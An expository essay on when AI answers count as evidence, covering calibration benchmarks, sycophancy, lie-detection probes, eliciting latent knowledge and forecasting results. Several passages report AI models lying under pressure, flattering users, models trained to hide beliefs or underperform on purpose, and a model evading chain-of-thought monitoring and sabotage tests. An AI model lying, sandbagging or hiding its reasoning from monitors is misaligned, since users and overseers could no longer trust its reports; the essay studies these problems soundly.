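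Accuracy explains part of these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. It did better than that, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, though the unknowable questions made this easier. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer gained much more than Gemini did from knowing which answers were weak.

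Other benchmarks let a model decline to answer, and subtract points for wrong answers to remove the reward for guessing. The company Artificial Analysis runs one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its score is:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Models lose no points for declining to answer. In the original results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. It gave wrong answers to about 31% of the questions, while GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

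By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, but scored 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54. The published figures imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable was wrong on about 22%. Carbon is therefore the better source for anyone whose loss from a wrong answer is more than about half their gain from a right one.

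Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Its score wasn't among the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. A model can thus achieve a low hallucination rate by declining many questions, including some it might have got right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

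All of these questions had known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproven conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance of settling each one, then tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers removed conjectures that were unclear or already settled, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 50%.

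The model's estimates still helped distinguish the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.714. It settled three of the 61 conjectures it had rated below 70%, and six of the 26 it had rated higher. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures but shouldn't expect to settle most of them. The AUC is imprecise because there were only nine successes and some of the conjectures had similar proofs. The way the model chose the list may also have exaggerated its overconfidence, since choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to select those it overestimated.

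### From the average to a particular question

The chemist could object that a model can be well calibrated on average but not on the subject she cares about. It might be right on 80% of all the claims it makes at 80% confidence, but on 95% of those about history and only 50% of those about liver toxicity.

One answer is to require calibration within each topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a method called multicalibration. It starts with a confidence for each answer and a set of answers that people have checked. An algorithm looks for the combination of topic and confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ most, giving more weight to larger groups. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats the search until the remaining errors are small. The researchers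 also formed groups from the model's written reasoning, such as answers for which it had considered several plausible options. They tested the corrections on new answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to two sets of exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two of short factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). The table gives the Brier scores:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
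| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all topics | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from applying a single correction to all topics, but correcting by topic helped on every set. Even one topic can be too broad a group to correct together. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%), but the model was right on only 50.0% of the answers for which it had considered several plausible options, and on 90.6% of the others. These figures come from fewer than a hundred answers, but the gap is large.

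This is the generality problem again, since a group containing only the chemist's untested compound would have no checked answers. Calibration by topic meets her objection as far as the checked answers allow, by showing how often the model is right, at a given confidence, about the compounds she considers similar to hers.

### When the topic changes

If nobody has checked a model's answers on a topic, its user has to hope that its calibration on other topics carries over. Kadavath and colleagues trained an estimator on trivia questions to predict whether their model knew an answer, then tried it on other tasks. On arithmetic, it separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong very well, with an AUC of 0.928, but its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.194. Training the estimator on arithmetic and other tasks as well lowered that score to 0.042. On a story-completion task,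 the trivia-trained estimator gave low confidence to almost everything, with an AUC of only 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431.

Later estimators have sometimes done better. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports an estimator trained on mathematics problems that stayed well calibrated on factual questions, where stated confidence and token probabilities were overconfident. Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections based on a model's reasoning also transferred well to other sets of questions, though each worked best on the set it came from. Hesitation in a model's reasoning may be a sign of error on many topics.

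If a model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on a new topic, a few checked answers can restore calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes work by Li and Yang in which 50 were enough to recover most of it. But in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the AUC fell to about 0.5 on biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration. At that level, discrimination is no better than chance, and no rescaling can help. The chemist could get a rough idea of which case applies to her by asking the model about 50 tested compounds that resemble hers. If it is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, she should ignore its confidence about the new compound too.

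## Whether a system reports what it believes

The chemist can be wrong to take her model's answer, or the confidence it states, as an expression of what the model believes. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly, so a model may learn to reassure or agree with its user even when everything else it does fits a different belief. It may also be following instructions that the user can't see.

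### What unfaithful reports cost

Suppose that a model's beliefs about toxicity are right 90% of the time, for toxic and harmless compounds alike. If the chemist could read these beliefs directly, a belief that her compound is toxic would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. But she only sees reports, and the model reports its belief faithfully 80% of the time, whatever the truth. The rest of the time it gives the opposite answer. It will call a toxic compound toxic if it has the right belief and reports it, or has the wrong belief and misreports it:

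0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

For a harmless compound, the chance of a "toxic" answer is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26. For a toxic one it is 0.74, so the likelihood ratio of the report is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. If 10% of such compounds are toxic, knowing the system's belief would have raised the probability that hers is toxic to 50%, but the report raises it to only 24%.

Better knowledge does little to fix this. If the model's beliefs were always right, a "toxic" report would still have a likelihood ratio of only 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and would raise the probability to 31%. A user loses more through unfaithful reports when the model knows more, so she has more reason to look for the belief behind its answer.

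### Testing whether answers contradict beliefs

A test of accuracy can't measure faithfulness, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a reason to say something false about the claim, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for somebody who would benefit from a falsehood. They then ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and they count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They count evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief separately.

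*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of the pressure. The model has to contradict a well-known fact, contradict a fact it learned privately from its instructions, stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages can't be used to judge current ones. The correlations still show that a developer can make a model's beliefs more accurate without making the model more honest.

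Ren and colleagues checked their automatic labels by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed on 86.4% of them. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question meant to remove the pressure. GPT-4o then admitted or denied having lied, and its response matched the label in 83.6% of cases.

The chemist can't use a lie rate from MASK to estimate how often a model will answer her own question unfaithfully. She asks in neutral terms, and MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. It would therefore count a model as honest even if the model consistently misreported its beliefs under neutral questioning. Writing a false press statement on request also differs from giving the requester a false answer, because the requester may know the statement is false. The results matter most to people who read a model's text without knowing its instructions,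 including anyone who uses a company's chatbot, since the company usually adds instructions that its customers don't see.

### Answers that follow the user's opinion

A user can put pressure on a model without meaning to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews how researchers have measured it. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then tested five assistants for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on matters of fact, or copied the user's mistakes. More recent tests measure particular forms of sycophancy. SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model flatters users' self-image. *Pander Score* (2026)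 cites an April 2026 article in *Nature* reporting that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

Sycophancy can weaken a model's agreement as evidence without weakening its disagreement. Suppose the chemist mentions that she thinks her compound is toxic. In 30% of cases the model agrees with her whatever it believes, and otherwise it reports its belief, which is right 90% of the time. It now answers "toxic" for 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 93%, of toxic compounds and for 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, of harmless ones, so its agreement favours "toxic" by a ratio of only about 2.5. But it answers "harmless" for 63% of harmless compounds and 7% of toxic ones, so its disagreement favours "harmless" by a ratio of 9, as strongly as the belief itself would. If she had not given her opinion, either answer would have had a ratio of 9.

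An answer that moves towards the user's view can still be faithful to what the model believes. If the user is a trained chemist, her opinion about a compound is evidence, and a model that knew little else about the compound would be right to change its belief. Its report would then be faithful, but she still couldn't treat it as a second opinion, because it would be partly based on her own.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

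Asking a model what it really believes doesn't solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model probably won't answer by examining its own internal states, because it only has to produce an answer that is reasonable given its training. A probe reads the network's activations instead of asking the model.

Training a probe normally takes statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt tried to do without the labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering it with "yes" and the other with "no", and had the probe give each statement a score between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the probe to make this quantity as small as possible across many questions:

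[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. A probe could make this term small by scoring every statement 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the scores is near 0. The two terms add up to 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.05 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

This method needs no answers from people, so in principle it could work on questions that nobody has settled. But truth isn't the only property that belongs to just one of two opposite statements. A probe could get an equally low total by detecting which statement most people would accept. The formula also doesn't determine whether a high score marks the true statements or the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method and found that it failed to generalize in very basic ways.

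The researchers also tested probes trained on labelled statements, which failed on sentences with "not". These probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The researchers then added the same facts without the "not", and 550 negated statements about companies, to the training, but accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%. The probes may have learned to recognise words that belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not".

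Later work suggests that part of this trouble depends on which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect on such facts from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, it classified negated facts almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0, but in the middle layers it classified them well.

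Probes can also work on subjects far from those they were trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing each with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on claims that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on claims about the meaning of Spanish words, on both the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. The wording classifier scored 0.49, so the probes must have picked up something beyond the choice of words. But probes trained only on "larger than" claims and tested only on "smaller than" claims scored 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. Having training claims varied enough to rule out false patterns seems to have mattered more than how close the new subject was. The chemist can't assume that a probe will work on liver toxicity just because it worked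 on some other part of chemistry.

Unfaithful reports are a harder test for probes, and they are where she would most want one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B carried over well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Training the probes on sycophantic lies and the other test cases as well solved this, which shows that the network does contain a signal that works across all of them. However, researchers could find that signal only because they already knew which answers were lies. Probes also carried over to sycophantic lies better in models that had only been through pretraining, so the training that turns a model into an assistant may make these lies harder to detect.

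It can be unclear whether a probe is reading the model's own belief or that of a character the model is playing. A model playing a conspiracy theorist will call false claims true, and a useful probe should still mark them as false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers they collected from three models playing such characters. Many failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

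Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models could reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose nobody has studied the chemist's compound, and a model tells her that no study has linked it to liver damage. A probe would rightly mark the sentence as true, but she might still conclude that the compound had been tested and found safe.

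### When training has made a model lie

In most of these experiments, researchers tell a model to lie or put it in a situation where it will. A model that has learned in training to conceal something poses a greater risk to users. Researchers can create such a model for testing, but they then have to show that it is lying. Training a model to say that the sky is green may change its belief, or may teach it to produce the words without any belief at all. To prove that the model still believes the sky is blue, researchers need a way to detect lies, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

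In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that earlier models built for this purpose held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 new models from two versions of Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters. One type believed that its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. For example, a model of the first type chose the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French.

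They tried three detectors that use the model's activations or output probabilities. The first is a probe trained on ready-made statements of fact paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read its activations as it answered. For the third, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

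| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the fall came from badly placed thresholds. On the trained models, the probe on the statement still had an AUC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest statements, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. Among 31 models told to lie, all the detectors did better on more capable models. Nobody has yet shown that this also holds for lies that come from training.

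Suppose the chemist uses such a detector on the model whose beliefs are right 90% of the time and whose reports are faithful 80% of the time, and that the detector correctly classifies 65% of the model's lies and 65% of its honest answers. A "toxic" answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 if it passes the detector and about 1.8 if the detector flags it, compared with 2.8 without a detector. If the detector were right 91% of the time, which was the best score that Cooney and colleagues' probes reached on one of the strongest open models under instructions to lie, the ratios would be about 7.4 and 0.49. A flagged "toxic" would then count against toxicity. The better detector would recover most of the evidence lost to unfaithful reports, while the weaker one would change her conclusion only a little. Cooney and colleagues likewise conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside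 other methods but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Simpler methods have sometimes done better than probes. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude models in five situations where they gave false answers. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers to questions that suggested a harmful purpose but answered neutral versions correctly. The researchers showed each model its own statements and asked whether they were true. This detected lies with an average AUC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when they used a version of the model with extra training in honesty. Truth probes did worse. The result is encouraging for people who can't inspect a network, but these models had learned to tell particular lies and hadn't been trained to defend them when asked about them in a different setting.

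### Training a model to say what it knows

Developers can train a model to report its beliefs faithfully by rewarding true answers to questions people can check, but the model may not be as honest about the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would leave the diamond on its pedestal, while others would lead to a theft and a camera that still shows a diamond. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the system has to represent the theft somewhere in its network, even though the video doesn't reveal it.

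Its developers now add a part called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter could answer every question about these cases correctly. A *direct translator* translates what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. If the system represents what is at each point in space, for instance, it finds the diamond's position and checks whether that is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

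On the simple cases, people's conclusions are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and developers can't use those cases in training because they would mislabel them. If a few mislabeled cases do get in, they make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and earns a higher reward than the other reporter.

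The chemist could face the same problem. Suppose a model can predict the toxicity of new compounds correctly 95% of the time, while toxicologists looking at the same structures are right 60% of the time. Developers train it on compounds whose effects are well known, where both are nearly always right. If the model has become a direct translator, its report that a new compound is toxic has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If it has become a human simulator, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and the chemist learns nothing if she has already reached the toxicologists' conclusion herself. The model's record on well-known compounds would be the same in both cases.

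*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable given what it observes. In the paper's model, an evaluator rewards the answers it judges most likely to be right. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, a system that performs optimally is certain to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still learn to simulate it.

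The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only training methods that don't favour any system over others that perform equally well in training. It shows that these methods can't guarantee honesty, but not how often they would fail. It doesn't apply to a method that favours direct translators for a reason other than training performance. The proof also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues think the problem could be harder if this assumption fails, since a system might represent the world in terms that have no simple human translation.

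Researchers have proposed several ways to make training favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered improving the labels, so that fewer cases fool people, and penalising features they expected a human simulator to have, such as needing more computation. They found possible cases where each approach would fail. For example, a penalty on computation would favour the human simulator if copying human reasoning took less computation than translating the system's own knowledge.

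The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. If two situations look the same on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, a human simulator must give the same answer in both, because it says what a person watching the camera would believe. A direct translator reports what the system itself believes, so its answers will differ. This reward isn't enough alone, because a reporter could also earn it by varying its answers in a way that has nothing to do with the diamond.

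*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. Users would then ask the trained model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will learn how judgements change as evaluators improve, and will extend that trend beyond any evaluator it has seen. But the training data doesn't determine how the trend continues beyond those evaluators, so the original problem could return there.

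The simplest approach has had partial success. Wang and colleagues trained models to give honest answers on unrelated material, without using any labels from the five situations in their tests. The share of honest answers in those situations rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they also added prompts that encouraged honesty. Honesty training therefore carries over to some cases it didn't cover, though about a third of the answers were still dishonest even with the prompts. The researchers could measure this only because they knew the right answers, which nobody knows in the situation that Christiano and colleagues worry about. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues' theorem helps explain why it is hard, but they offer no solution.

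### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be better evidence of a belief than the answer, because the model uses its earlier steps to produce later ones and may not be able to reach the answer to a hard problem without them. Smolin and Wilder's experiment fits this, since a model's answers to a case varied with the reasoning it had written.

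A model's reasoning can also reveal a belief that is missing from its answer. In one of Cooney and colleagues' examples, a model was asked whether it believed the user was male or female. It wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then told the user that it had no such information. When GPT-5.5 Pro read the models' reasoning and answers to judge whether they had lied, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, far better than that of the probes. But the researchers had kept only answers for which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, so the score partly reflects this selection.

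A model's chain of thought is less useful as evidence of what it believes when the model leaves things out. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. It reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model in September 2026, says that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tests.

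OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But a model can become harder to read even as its behaviour improves, which makes the improvement harder for outsiders to confirm.

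The tests concern misbehaviour rather than beliefs about molecules, so they don't show that Astra's reasoning about a compound would be misleading. But they do affect how much the chemist can conclude from finding nothing suspicious. If a model that was shading its answer to please her would reveal this in its reasoning 90% of the time, and an honest model's reasoning would never look suspicious, then clean reasoning would cut the odds of shading to a tenth of what they were. If the model would reveal it only half the time, clean reasoning would only halve the odds. Omissions do less to weaken the evidence from an explicit statement. If the reasoning says that similar compounds damage the liver and the answer says that hers is probably safe, she has good grounds to doubt the answer, however much else the model leaves out.

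Future models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each word. Some experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

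## Answers to questions that training did not cover

Nobody has tested the chemist's compound, so no source records whether it is toxic. Even if a model's reports match its beliefs, they may give her nothing beyond what its sources contained. She needs to know how accurate a model's beliefs are on questions its sources don't answer.

### Recall, inference and prediction

When a model's training text states the answer to a question, the model recalls that answer. If somebody asks whether a paracetamol overdose damages the liver, the model can repeat the answer found in thousands of documents. This helps a person who hasn't read those documents, but the answer is only as reliable as the documents.

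A model infers an answer when its training text implies something that nobody has written. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson made a well-known inference of this kind from two groups of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A model that drew the same conclusion from the same papers would be giving its user an answer that appears in none of them.

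A model makes a prediction when nobody yet knows the answer and no existing text settles it, as with next spring's interest rates or the result of an experiment nobody has run. The chemist's question calls for a prediction, although papers on related compounds make some answers more likely. In mathematics, by contrast, the axioms already settle most of the open problems that mathematicians work on, so a model that solves one has made an inference, however difficult.

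Only answers that a system inferred or predicted, rather than recalled, can show that its beliefs are evidence beyond its sources. Users usually can't tell which kind of answer they have received, so researchers who want to rule out recall ask questions that had no written answer when the model's training ended.

### Forecasts of events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which systems give probabilities for 500 future events every two weeks. The answers don't exist yet, so no training text can contain them. Half the questions come from databases (for example, whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record in a month). The other half come from platforms where people bet on or forecast events (for example, whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030).

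The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported the first results, in which expert forecasters beat the best language model. In autumn 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference like the observed one about 41% of the time.

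That is weaker than showing that the newest systems and superforecasters forecast equally well. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so the newest systems have answered none of the same questions, and the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says that its comparison grows less reliable over time.

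Another problem is that the systems were shown existing forecasts. In the main competition, each question from a prediction platform comes with that platform's own forecast, which forecasters call the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and that it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

A system that copies a market price can still inform a reader who hasn't seen it, because such markets are fairly accurate. But if the market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 36%, a reader who already knows that learns nothing from the system's answer. The system would have answered 36% whether or not the cut was coming, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the price.

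In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out what a forecaster would score by copying. The table uses an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
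| Superforecasters in July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price, and worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus could test, 442 were significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would be significantly better than the price without that correction. Other people had singled out those two before Dominus ran the analysis, which is some reason to read their results uncorrected. The forecasts from Cassi's system probably do contain information that the market price lacks, but the evidence for this is much weaker than its place on the leaderboard suggests.

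The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which professional human forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time and the systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, a team of ten systems faced a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The systems' average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 means the teams did equally well. A year earlier, it was −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, again too close to 0 to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system that summer.

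On 5 September 2026, an AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning such a large contest usually takes some luck, so the team results are better evidence of the systems' accuracy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) judges that AI systems are now close to human performance. A year earlier, he argued that they couldn't compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

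These systems search the news, often combine several models, and forecast from what they find instead of answering from memory. Their success shows that a language model with current information can reach sound conclusions about future events. The chemist can't assume the same of a model that answers from memory about a molecule that hasn't been in the news.

### Predictions of experiments

Experiments are closer to her case. *BrainBench*, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether language models could predict results in neuroscience. Each question gave two versions of a real study's summary, one with the result altered, and the model had to pick the true one. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that models were right 81% of the time and human neuroscientists 63%. A model with extra training in neuroscience reached 86%. Guessing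 would have scored 50%, so a model's choice was evidence of about 4.3 to 1 for the version it picked, and an expert's about 1.7 to 1. But choosing between two summaries is easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the rest of the summary may contain hints.

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar removed those hints. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how different people would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the average simulated responses between versions. Smolin and Wilder later used the same collection to study whether models have coherent beliefs.

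*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of a paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) says the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training text, which is hard to explain by recall. It also reports low correlations for field experiments, which researchers run in everyday settings, and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. GPT-4 is an old model, but its failures are still informative because they came on questions that sound much like the ones it got right.

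In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of studies. Economists often register a description of an experiment before running it. She gave models these descriptions and had them forecast the size of each effect without web access. She then compared the forecasts with results that first became public after the models' reported training cutoffs. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 forecasts from 21 papers.

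She measured errors in standard deviations (SD), which put different outcomes on one scale. If a school's test scores have an SD of 15 points, an error of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. For comparison, she also calculated the errors from always predicting no effect and from predicting the average effect in the other papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
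| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
| Always no effect | – | – | 0.040 |

The comparison with simple rules matters because most effects were small, and someone who knew only that would also have made small errors. A small error alone therefore doesn't show that a model understood an experiment. Astra's mean squared error was about 39% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average effect. Part of Astra's remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, which measure the true effect imprecisely because they include a limited number of people. On the questions for which Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was about 55% lower than that rule's error.

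About as many results fell within the models' stated ranges as the models had predicted, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to forecast. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the descriptions were longer, which suggests that the models used the details. However, the sample is small, a few papers produced much of the total error, and the differences between recent models weren't always statistically significant.

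### How answers leak in

All of these results depend on the model not having seen the answers. If it has seen them, which researchers call leakage, the test measures recall instead of prediction.

Results can leak into training because scientists give talks, post drafts and speak to journalists before they publish. Vivalt looked for the earliest public trace of each result and excluded papers whose findings had appeared too early. She also had the models flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the papers she kept but some in the papers she excluded, so the check could detect at least some leaks. She then repeated the analysis without the papers whose results the models had forecast best, since a leak would make forecasts more accurate.

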